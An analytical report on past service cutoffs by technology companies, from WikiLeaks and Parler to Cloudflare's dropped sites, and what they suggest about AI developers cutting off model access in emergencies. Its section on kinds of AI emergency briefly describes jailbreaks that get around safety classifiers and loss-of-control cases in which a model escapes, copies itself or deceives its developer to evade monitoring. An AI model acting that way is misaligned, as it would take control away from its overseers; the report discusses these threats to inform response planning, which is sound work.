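# What past service cutoffs by technology companies suggest about how AI developers would act in an emergency

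## Service cutoffs, who can make them, and what counts as an AI emergency

A service cutoff occurs when a supplier ends or blocks a service that a customer, a group of users or a whole country already uses. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, to bar every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

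Suppliers of cloud computing, payments, network connections and software have cut off service several times since 2010, often within hours or days and often without a court order. Frontier developers, the companies that train and serve the most capable models, can also cut off service and may have to do so in an AI emergency. An AI emergency is a situation in which a model's misuse, behaviour, theft or newly found capability threatens severe harm and calls for a decision within hours or days. There have been few such emergencies so far, so cutoffs in neighbouring industries are some of the better evidence on how a developer would act in one.

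### Choice, compulsion and pressure

A cutoff is unilateral if the supplier chooses to make it without being legally required to, and compelled if a law, sanction, court or government order requires it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, made a unilateral cutoff in 2017 when it dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer because it found the content reprehensible. Many cases fall between the two, because officials who cannot or would rather not give a legal order can still ask, warn or threaten the supplier.

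American lawyers call this informal government pressure "jawboning". Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, describes it as the use of informal means to push others, usually private companies, to do what officials cannot or do not want to compel. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten companies with regulatory sanctions to make them break ties with an advocacy group the officials dislike. Lakier reads this rule as categorical, so officials break it by making even a mild threat, whether or not the company gives way. But *Vullo* protects speech, and the Court did not decide how far the rule applies when officials press a company to withdraw a product on national security grounds. The rule also helps only if someone sues, and Lakier expects many incidents never to reach court.

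Overcompliance means cutting off more people or services than the law or order requires, usually to avoid legal risk or because finer sorting is impractical. In *Secondary sanctions, overcompliance and human rights*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Douhan (2023) attributes overcompliance with economic sanctions to vague and overlapping rules, heavy penalties and complex licensing. Some of the forms Douhan lists, such as onerous paperwork, extra fees and delay, stop short of refusal. In one settlement cited in the report, Uphold HQ, an American money services business, paid about $72,000 over alleged sanctions violations that carried a maximum civil penalty of about $44.5 million. The possibility of such a large penalty gives a firm good reason to turn away a lawful customer whose status it cannot check. Douhan holds a UN mandate on the harm that unilateral sanctions do, and the report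 is accordingly severe on them, but its account of why firms overcomply does not depend on that view.

Anthropic's case involved several of these types in a single day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying unsuccessfully to get the company to pull its newest model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. This was informal pressure until the letter made it compulsion. The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's cutoff went further. Online services usually know where a customer pays from but seldom know the customer's citizenship, so Anthropic may not have been able to make a narrower cutoff that evening. Its response still counts as overcompliance under the definition above, which does not imply blame.

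### Where a supplier can cut

An online service rests on a chain of suppliers, which engineers call the stack. What a customer loses depends on which of them withdraws.

| Layer | What the supplier does | What the customer loses | How easily the customer can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Distributes apps to phones | New installations and updates; installed copies and the website keep working | Hard on iPhones, easier on Android phones; a website can stand in |
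| Hosting | Runs the customer's site and stores its data | The whole service, until it runs somewhere else | Many hosts compete, but a large service may need days or weeks to move |
| Protection against traffic attacks | Absorbs the floods of junk traffic that attackers send to overwhelm a site | The shield; the site stays up until someone attacks it | Few firms can absorb the largest attacks; a skilled operator can build a substitute |
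| Network transit | Carries traffic between one network and the rest of the internet | Some routes, and with them speed and reliability; all contact if every carrier refuses | Fairly easy for large networks, which buy from several carriers |
| Payments | Moves money by card or transfer | Income, and the means to pay others | Hard, since a few card networks dominate; bank transfers, domestic card systems and cryptocurrency do part of the job |
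| AI model access | Runs the model and returns its answers | The answers, and every product feature built on them | Often quick, by switching to a rival or older model, unless only one model can do the task |

Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, lost two of these layers in quick succession in 2021. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and then Amazon, its web host, dropped it, which took the website offline, according to the Cato Institute. Losing attack protection can matter less. After Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, the forum moved to new infrastructure, stayed online and became harder to take down, according to an analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. This is only one case, and a site with a less determined or capable operator might not have survived. By contrast, EFF, a digital rights group,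 counts payment processors, along with app stores, among the chokepoints that many online businesses cannot function without.

Suppliers also differ in how precisely they can restrict service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the technology newsletter Stratechery that services in the top half of the stack tend to control individual pieces of content. The campaign Protect the Stack says that most suppliers lower down cannot tailor an intervention to be proportionate. *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, by the Cloudflare executives Prince and Starzak, gives the example of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. A restriction there takes effect worldwide, so the law of the most restrictive country ends up applying everywhere.

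AI model access is unusual because other companies build on it as they build on hosting, yet a developer that serves its own model can refuse one account, one country or one kind of question. When such a developer cuts off everyone, the cause is more likely to be a decision or a lack of preparation than a technical limit. The June order was a partial exception, because the developer probably could not tell which users it covered.

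### How a developer controls access

Most customers reach a frontier model through an API, which lets their software use a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The customer's program sends a prompt with a key that identifies the account, and the server checks the key, runs the model and sends back an answer. Because the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) never leave the server, whoever runs it can stop the service at any moment. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) use the term "deployment corrections" for such restrictions on access, which range from blocking one user to full shutdown.

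Fully shutting down a model becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other firms to build much on it. When firms have built products on a model, shutting it down can break those products and drive the firms to a competitor, and in some industries people could die.

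A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that nobody can recall released weights and that users can more easily remove the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

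Cloud resellers can also cut off access to models, even those whose weights stay private. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through its Bedrock service. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to revoke access to the two models on Bedrock. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer's access to any model on its own initiative if the customer breaks the rules or does not respond to its enquiries.

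A reseller also limits what the developer can see. For Anthropic's earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw them. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days and have people review it. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, may review it and shares none of it with the developer. Customers eligible for one AWS programme are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. A developer that suspects misuse on Bedrock therefore has to rely on AWS to find it.

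Developers may be unable to cut off models installed on isolated government networks. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had a motive to argue this because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The claim is still plausible, because a developer can't remotely shut off a model on a classified network that has no connection to its servers.

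### Four kinds of AI emergency

Cutting off access works best against a wave of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer loosens its usage limits, people build autonomous agents on the model, and journalists discover that some of the agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limits for everyone except customers on a safety-critical list, then spends months identifying the culprits. This works because the misuse runs through accounts that the company controls. The company will cut off fewer innocent users if it can distinguish their accounts from those of the culprits.

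When a developer finds that a safeguard is broken, it needs to make a wider cutoff. Developers protect a model partly with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and once one circulates, any account might use it. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company withdraws its model even from trusted customers, because attackers could hijack their accounts, and uses the time to make a repair.

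In such a case, it is hard to decide whether the break is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, from narrow ones, and says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to the narrow kind. If that is right, a developer that shut down at every jailbreak could not keep any model in service.

When a model acts harmfully on its own, cutting off customers helps only if the model is acting through their accounts, as a coding agent does when it damages the systems it was set to work on. A cutoff would not affect a model loose inside the developer's own network, or one that had copied itself elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In adversarial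 cases, the system intentionally undermines human control. Others are accidental, as when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For both, Gruetzemacher proposes targeting the infrastructure the systems run on, such as data centres and networks. For the worst adversarial cases, the proposal includes shutting off power, even if this causes catastrophic collateral damage. It has not yet been tested in an incident on that scale.

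A developer's own cutoff helps least when a model's weights have been stolen. The thief has a copy and needs nothing more from the developer, so cutting off customers would harm only bystanders. A cloud company could still help if it found the thief running the model on its computers and stopped renting them to the thief. Theft can also cause an emergency at another company. In the broken-safeguard scenario, the attackers developed their method using a rival developer's leaked model.

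Legislators have defined AI emergencies a little differently. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the "critical safety incidents" in California's frontier AI law include weight theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Both that law and New York's RAISE Act, whose definition appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also count a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. None of these categories covers a safeguard found broken before anyone has been harmed, when a cutoff can still prevent the damage. Anthropic understood the government to be alleging such a failure in June.

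### The questions and the choice of cases

Comparing cutoffs as different as a blocked payment account and a withdrawn AI model requires a fixed set of questions:

1. What triggered the cutoff?
2. Who decided, inside the company or outside it?
3. How long did it take?
4. What notice did the customer get, and what chance to appeal?
5. What justification did the supplier give: a law, a contract term, a danger, a principle?
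6. Who else lost service?
7. Did the cutoff achieve its purpose?
8. Did anyone reverse it, and when?

How quickly users lost access in the June case depends on which event one counts from. They lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. on the Friday, roughly a day after Amazon called officials to report a jailbreak, nine hours after the government's 90-minute ultimatum and less than five hours after the legal order. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them.

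The cases run from WikiLeaks in 2010 to the Anthropic models in 2026. They are the best documented ones, where company statements, court papers or detailed reporting show who acted and when. Together they cover every layer in the table and include both chosen and compelled cutoffs. They are not a random sample. Nearly all the suppliers are American, and the customers tend to be notorious, powerful or at war.

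Choosing well-documented cases also tends to leave out refusals. A cutoff produces angry customers, public explanations and sometimes a lawsuit, whereas a company that quietly declines to cut someone off usually leaves no public record. Prince and Starzak wrote in 2022 that Cloudflare received thousands of calls a day to end its security services for content that someone found offensive, and that most of these never made the news. Cloudflare had ended service out of its own revulsion at content twice. These figures do not give a refusal rate, since many of the calls must have concerned the same sites or had no merit, but they suggest that the public record greatly underrepresents refusals.

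Pressure from officials is similarly hard to count, and Lakier concedes that its informality makes it difficult to say anything definitive about its scale. Some cutoffs also go unnoticed, particularly those by companies that manage domain names. *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (2025) describes these companies' interventions as less visible than those of the big platforms and often overlooked. Even Anthropic's refusal to pull its model on 12 June probably became public only because a legal order followed within hours. The cases are therefore better evidence of how companies carry out a cutoff than of how readily they decide on one, and any estimate from them of how often companies choose a cutoff will probably be too high.

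## Amazon and others cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 and Parler in 2021

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks on 1 December 2010, the day after a US senator's staff called the company to ask about it. Amazon had hosted the site, which publishes leaked documents, for only a few days. WikiLeaks had just begun releasing some 250,000 US diplomatic cables. It moved to servers rented from Amazon after attackers flooded its Swedish host with junk traffic, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2010).

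### WikiLeaks and the senator's call

The callers worked for Joe Lieberman, the chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported that Lieberman had already urged the federal government to shut WikiLeaks down, and that he cheered when Amazon told his staff it had dropped the site. Techdirt's *Amazon Bows To US Censorship Pressure* (2010) quoted his call for every other company hosting WikiLeaks to "immediately terminate" its relationship with the site. This was informal government pressure. Lieberman could question and embarrass a company, but he could not order it to drop a customer, and no court order or sanction required Amazon to act.

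Amazon denied that the inquiry had prompted its decision. In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it also denied that the traffic attacks were the reason, saying it had fended them off. It said WikiLeaks had broken Amazon's terms of service. One of the terms it cited required customers to own or control the rights to their content and to ensure that using it would not injure anyone (the term also appears in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why Amazon Caved, and What It Means for the Rest of Us*, 2010).

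An article on Common Dreams (2010) concluded that it was impossible to know whether the senator's office had directly caused the decision. The timing suggests that the call at least sped up the decision. Amazon did not screen customers in advance, and if WikiLeaks was breaking these terms on Wednesday, it had been breaking them since it became a customer. But the cables were in the news all week, and Amazon may have acted without prompting. Human Rights First (2010), an advocacy group, wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to ask how the company had decided. Even the Supreme Court's later ruling in *Vullo* might not help a customer in this position, because it forbids threats, and a staff inquiry followed by a public appeal can be made without one.

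Losing Amazon did WikiLeaks little lasting damage. The site went back to a Swedish host. According to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), the site's domain-name provider dropped it late on Thursday, saying that attacks on the site endangered other clients. WikiLeaks went offline for several hours and returned on Friday under a Swiss address.

### The payment block and the Icelandic courts

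Losing payments did WikiLeaks far more harm. Shortly after the cables appeared, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to it. The two card companies also ended their contract with DataCell, the firm that collected the donations, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. WikiLeaks estimated that its revenue fell by 95%, according to the digital rights network EDRi. WikiLeaks had reason to overstate the loss because it was campaigning against the block. But a steep fall is plausible, since most of its income came from donations and few donors had an equally easy way to pay.

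DataCell sued Valitor, a Visa subcontractor, in Iceland. Valitor had closed DataCell's payment gateway without notice on 8 July 2011, just as donations to WikiLeaks were starting to pass through it, according to *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015). In July 2012 a Reykjavik court ordered Valitor to resume processing payments. On 24 April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court agreed that Valitor had ended the contract unlawfully. It gave Valitor 15 days to reopen the gateway or pay 800,000 krónur (about $6,800) a day, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013).

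WikiLeaks and DataCell then sued for 9 billion krónur in damages, according to WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013). In 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded about 1.2 billion, or roughly $10 million, and Valitor planned to appeal, according to a news report copied in News Sniffer's *Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn*. WikiLeaks' side won, but the Supreme Court's order came more than 21 months after the gateway closed, and a remedy that slow is little use to a customer who needs service restored in days.

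### What Amazon had told Parler before the Capitol attack

Amazon's cutoff of Parler in January 2021 is much better documented, because Parler sued within hours and both companies filed emails and sworn statements. Parler had been an AWS customer since June 2018. It moderated posts mostly after they were published, through a "jury" of trained users who voted on whether a reported post broke the rules.

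Amazon Web Services (2021) said in a court brief that it began receiving reports of violent threats on Parler in mid-November 2020. On 17 November it sent Parler two examples and asked whether such posts broke Parler's own policies. Two days later Parler replied that it had referred one to its "regular contact for investigation". Amazon says it reported more than 100 further posts over the next seven weeks, including calls to hang Georgia's secretary of state and to form militias and choose targets for 20 January, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration. It told the court that Parler was slow to remove such posts and sometimes needed several reminders.

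*Declaration of Amy Peikoff* (Peikoff, 2021) is the sworn account of Parler's chief policy officer. Peikoff said that Parler investigated and removed the flagged posts, that Amazon flagged nothing specific between 19 December and 8 January, and that none of Amazon's emails before then called Parler's moderation a breach of contract. On the day of the riot, Amazon forwarded a general complaint without examples. Peikoff replied by describing Parler's measures, and the next day Amazon told Parler to consider the matter "resolved".

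Other Amazon staff were trying to sell Parler more services. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, swore in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion* (2021) that Amazon had offered financing in September and discussed moving Parler to Amazon's proprietary database in November. In December an Amazon account manager, writing to Parler about the abuse reports, said he was "definitely in this journey with you".

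Both accounts can be largely true. Amazon had complained about individual posts for weeks, so Parler knew it had a problem with violent content. But if Peikoff is right about the emails, Parler had no warning before 8 January that its account was at risk. Fortune (2021) reported an Amazon executive's sworn statement that Parler never took action on the reports. That goes further than Amazon's letter to Parler of 9 January, in which the company wrote that Parler removed some violent content, "but not always with urgency".

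### From the riot to the shutdown

On Wednesday 6 January, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Biden's victory. Apple was the first to act against Parler, on Friday morning. In an email that BuzzFeed News (2021) printed in full, Apple's App Review Board cited complaints that people had used Parler to plan the attack and were still using it to plan more. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to remove all objectionable content and submit a written plan for better moderation, or lose its place in the App Store. It had warned Parler about moderation before. Google sent a similar ultimatum a few hours later and, according to a timeline by the Republican lawmakers Buck and Lee, removed the app the same day. Amazon's court brief dates the removal to Saturday.

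Twitter banned Trump on Friday too, and new users rushed to Parler, expecting him to follow. The site broke down for about seven hours that afternoon and evening, while reports of about 26,000 posts piled up. Matze says Amazon's engineers helped with the overload until about 4 p.m. Pacific time and then stopped. Amazon also sent Parler new examples of violent posts that day and called its executives about moderation.

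The two companies spoke again on Saturday morning. Peikoff described a plan to use volunteers to search more actively for violent posts. Apple removed the app that afternoon, and Amazon sent its own letter that day. Amazon wrote that it had reported 98 posts that clearly encouraged violence, that the number of such posts was rising and that volunteers could not keep up. It attached screenshots of several posts and quoted Matze's public remark that he didn't "feel responsible for any of this". Amazon would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, just over 24 hours after the letter, and preserve the data so that Parler could move elsewhere.

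On Sunday afternoon Peikoff asked Amazon to reconsider and said Parler would switch on software that evening to hide posts likely to incite violence until a jury had cleared them. Amazon replied that it was open to a call. Matze, who joined a call shortly before the shutdown, later swore that Amazon's team had emphatically ruled out a temporary suspension. By then, according to Peikoff, the jury had reviewed all but about 1,000 of the 26,000 reported posts. Amazon still shut Parler down overnight, less than three days after Apple's email.

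Nothing Parler offered on Sunday changed the outcome. Amazon may well have been right to doubt software that had been running for only about an hour, but it had already made its decision and was mainly offering to help Parler move off its servers.

The shutdown may not have gone smoothly. Matze says Amazon left its domain name service running for Parler until some time on Monday, which directed attackers to Parler's backup data centres. He also says Parler could not reach its own data to check Amazon's claims in court, despite Amazon's promise to preserve it.

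Amazon has never publicly named the person who decided to suspend Parler. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) attributed the decision to its trust and safety team's review process and said that the company's leadership had not stepped outside that process. Pressure had built up inside the company by then. Employees had publicly demanded a ban and complained to management, according to BuzzFeed News, and two executives told the court that Parler users had threatened Amazon's drivers, facilities and executives. Parler also brought in only about $300,000 a month, which is little by Amazon's standards, so the case is weak evidence of how a supplier behaves when a cutoff is expensive.

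Amazon's letter to Congress also suggests that it rarely cuts customers off over content. In 2020 its team handled thousands of abuse reports and acted against specific content or resources in about 75 accounts, excluding spam, malware and phishing. In most cases the customer removed the content. Amazon said it had terminated no customer over content since 2017, though it counts suspensions like Parler's separately. It suspended Parler within five days of the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

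### The ruling in *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*

Parler asked the federal court in Seattle to order Amazon to restore service until trial. It relied mainly on antitrust and contract law, with a related claim that Amazon had interfered with its business. Free speech rights were not at issue, because the First Amendment binds only the government. To get the order, Parler generally had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favoured the order. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, ten days after Parler sued.

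Parler's antitrust claim required an agreement between Amazon and another party to restrain trade. Parler alleged that Amazon had acted to protect Twitter, a larger customer. Rothstein (2021), in *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had acted together. An Amazon executive also swore that, to the executive's knowledge, they had never discussed Parler. Parler had argued that Amazon tolerated similar posts on Twitter, but Amazon had not yet started hosting Twitter's feed under a contract it had announced in December.

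For its contract claim, Parler relied on a clause that let either side terminate if the other committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days of notice. Amazon had given Parler little more than one day. But the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and another section let it suspend a customer that was in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke Amazon's rules. Rothstein therefore saw no need to decide whether Amazon had suspended or terminated the account, since the contract allowed Amazon to do either immediately.

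Under this reading, the 30-day clause gave Parler almost no protection, because it applied only to a customer in breach and the same breach let Amazon bypass it. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a commentary on the ruling, Goldman calls the contract claim doomed because such agreements contain many escape hatches. Goldman's co-author, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani, felt the result was unfair but accepted that Amazon could at least suspend Parler immediately. Large suppliers write most of these contracts, and AWS's terms for AI models on Bedrock contain a similar right to suspend.

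Rothstein accepted that Parler might suffer the most financial harm, and that being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm. But Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of its loss, and reinstating it would have brought back the same violent posts before moderation had improved. Two weeks after the riot, Rothstein rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host such posts.

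The ruling was preliminary. It came before the parties had exchanged evidence, and it did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler dropped the federal suit on 2 March and sued the same day in Washington state court for defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. Parler argued in the new complaint that a customer needs 30 days to fix a problem or find another host, according to Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state*. Amazon moved that case to federal court, and Rothstein later sent it back to the county court, according to The Chronicle, a Washington newspaper. The federal litigation ended without a final decision on whether Amazon had broken the contract.

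### Five weeks offline and a slow return

Matze had expected to be back within 12 hours, then within a week. Parler told the court that six other hosts had turned it down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler?* reported that about a week after the shutdown, Parler put up a placeholder page with help from Epik, which managed its domain name, and DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned firm. The social network returned in mid-February with a new host, SkySilk, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. Parler, which had warned of its "extinction", was offline for about five weeks.

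Other suppliers had left in the meantime. Matze says they included the database firm ScyllaDB, the payment processor Stripe and the messaging service Slack, and that several cited Amazon's accusations. Parler had coordinated its jury of almost 600 people through Slack, so losing Slack made moderation harder just when suppliers were demanding more of it. ScyllaDB gave 30 days' notice, which suggests that at least some suppliers could leave in an orderly way.

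Apple rejected Parler again on 25 February. Through simple searches, it had found swastikas in profile pictures and racist and misogynistic posts, according to Fortune (2021). After further talks, Apple (2021) told Parler on 14 April that it would approve an updated app with better moderation. Google still had the app suspended on 16 April, when it told Congress that Parler could return if it complied with the rules but had so far declined to do so (Google, 2021).

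*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts before and after Parler tightened its rules and found a significant fall on every toxicity measure used. Links to conspiracy and pseudoscience news also fell substantially, though users shared more links to other questionable sources. The study found that existing users became less toxic, though the departure of some more extreme users may also have contributed to the fall. Apple's conditions for readmission may therefore have achieved more on Parler itself than the shutdown did.

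Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that Parler users' overall use of fringe platforms did not fall after Amazon's ban, a result cited in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024). These users could go to Gab, Rumble and Telegram. Amazon's stated aim was the narrower one of stopping people from using its servers to incite violence before the inauguration. It achieved that, since Parler was little more than a welcome page on 20 January. It is much harder to tell whether the ban prevented any violence, because people could plan it elsewhere.

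### Private censorship, and whether the companies coordinated

Critics saw three powerful companies silencing a political community within days, with no court involved. Matze called it a coordinated attack to kill competition. Buck and Lee wrote to the companies in March that the timing and the lack of procedural fairness created "the appearance of close coordination". Evelyn Douek, then a lecturer at Harvard Law School, raised an objection that does not depend on coordination. Douek argued in WRVO's *Judge Refuses To Reinstate Parler After Amazon Shut It Down* that web hosts make such decisions out of public view, so it is hard to hold them to account. Douek was also unimpressed by the 98 posts Amazon cited, and asked whether Amazon had read the rest of the internet or its own site.

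The usual reply is that Amazon is a private company and may choose its customers. Parler had agreed to Amazon's rules and broken them. Balasubramani adds that a court order forcing Amazon to host content could itself violate the First Amendment by compelling a company to carry speech. Goldman points to the legal and reputational risks of serving Parler knowing that people used it to incite violence, and blames Parler for relying on a single supplier. Joan Donovan, an extremism researcher then at Harvard, told the same programme that companies had no other way to stop the rioters from regrouping.

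This reply is a strong argument that Amazon had the right to act, but it hardly answers Douek. A company can act within its rights and still decide inconsistently, and Balasubramani thought it obvious that current events and public relations had prompted Amazon's decision. A customer also has less choice about relying on one supplier when six alternatives refuse it in the same week.

There is little evidence that Amazon, Apple and Google coordinated. Amazon told Congress that it had no contact with Apple or Google about Parler before acting, and Apple and Google each told Congress that they had decided independently. All three had an interest in denying coordination, and no court tested their statements, because Parler's federal antitrust claim concerned Amazon and Twitter rather than the app stores. But the companies had little need to talk. Apple and Amazon had separate histories of complaints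 about Parler, the riot was an obvious trigger for all three, and Apple's private ultimatum became public on the day it was sent. Apple and Amazon both quoted Matze's remark about not feeling responsible, but that remark was also public.

More likely, each company reacted separately to the riot and then to what the others had done. Once Apple and Google had acted, Amazon would have stood out as the company keeping Parler online ten days before an inauguration that some Parler users were threatening to attack. According to Matze, Slack cited Amazon's decision when it dropped Parler. A customer can therefore lose most of its suppliers in a few days without any agreement among them. A supplier that hesitates in an emergency may also find it harder to keep serving a customer once a rival has cut that customer off.

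## Cloudflare ends service to the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Amazon could point to rules against violent content when it suspended Parler. Cloudflare, by contrast, had long maintained that judging its customers' content was not its job, yet it dropped the Daily Stormer in 2017, 8chan in 2019 and Kiwi Farms in 2022. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published his reasons each time, so these cases give an unusually clear view of how a company treats its stated principle under pressure.

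### How a site goes offline without losing its host

Cloudflare acts as a reverse proxy, a relay between a site's visitors and the server that holds the site. It does not store most of the sites it protects. When someone looks up a site's name, Cloudflare answers with an address on its own network. The visitor's request goes to that address, where Cloudflare discards traffic that looks like an attack and forwards the rest to the site's server. This hides the server's address from attackers, so they have to flood Cloudflare's network, which is large enough to absorb the traffic.

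If Cloudflare withdraws, the site's files stay where they are, but its domain name stops working until the operator points it elsewhere. The operator then has to find another protection service or leave the server exposed. An attack can cost as little as $10, according to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), so a widely hated site is unlikely to stay up for long without protection.

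Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so they could knock it offline. They took it down as soon as the protection ended, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*. Withdrawing protection from such a site therefore in effect lets anonymous attackers decide whether it stays up, which Prince called vigilante justice.

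### The Daily Stormer, August 2017

In August 2017 a driver killed Heather Heyer, who was protesting against a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, caused an outcry with its coverage of her death. GoDaddy, which managed the site's domain name, dropped it the following Monday, and Google cancelled the site's attempt to register with Google instead, according to Gizmodo's *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer*. Cloudflare had always served such sites and was proud of it, but that Tuesday its staff argued about whether to continue.

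Prince ended the argument the next day by cutting off the Daily Stormer. In an email to employees that Gizmodo obtained, he said that the decision was his own, that it was arbitrary and that it differed from what he had discussed with senior staff the day before. "I woke up this morning in a bad mood," he wrote. He had called the legal team to tell them his plan, and then had the trust and safety team stop the service. He didn't mention any notice to the site in the email or in his public post.

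In the public post, Prince gave a more respectable reason. He wrote that Cloudflare could not stay neutral after the Daily Stormer's operators claimed that it secretly supported their ideology. He relied on a contract term that let Cloudflare drop any user at its sole discretion.

Prince then spent most of the post arguing against what he had just done. He wrote that due process means people can know the rules of a system before they take part in it, and that courts and legislators, unlike companies, have the legitimacy to restrict content. Since 2013, Cloudflare had stated in its transparency reports that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, and Prince thought it would now be a little harder to refuse a government that wanted a site taken down. *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2017) reported that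 EFF also called the decisions by Cloudflare and other companies a dangerous precedent.

### 8chan, August 2019

Prince had told staff in 2017 that the exception must not set a precedent, and Cloudflare's stated policy was still neutrality. The company had also begun watching for potential hate sites on its network and alerting the police to signs of violence.

On Saturday 3 August 2019, a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have posted a manifesto shortly beforehand on 8chan, a barely moderated message board. The attackers at mosques in Christchurch and a synagogue in Poway, California, had used the board similarly earlier that year. Cloudflare announced on Sunday evening that it would drop 8chan. *Cloudflare Ditches 8chan. What Happens Now?* (Newman, 2019) describes this as nearly two days after the shooting. Cloudflare gave 8chan until midnight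 Pacific time, and the board was down from early Monday, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*.

This time Cloudflare's stated reason looked more like a rule. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince wrote that Cloudflare would tolerate reprehensible content but not platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design". He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He also repeated that Cloudflare lacked the political legitimacy to judge content, and admitted that it had yet to define a policy it could enforce consistently. Although the new test explained this decision, other customers could not use it to predict much about the next one.

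Prince expected 8chan to return as the Daily Stormer had, which quickly came back through a Cloudflare competitor and boasted of having more readers than ever. He wrote that dropping 8chan relieved the pressure on Cloudflare and solved the company's problem, but not the internet's. His admission suggests that a supplier may cut off a customer even when it doesn't expect the cutoff to work, because it gains a good deal when the customer becomes someone else's responsibility.

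### Kiwi Farms and the policy of 31 August 2022

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose users harass people they dislike, often for being transgender or disabled, and collect personal information about them. Some targets have killed themselves. Many suppliers had already stopped serving the forum. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal banned it in 2016, and in 2021 the company that registered its domain name gave it 14 days to find another registrar. According to Vu and colleagues, none of this reduced the forum's overall activity.

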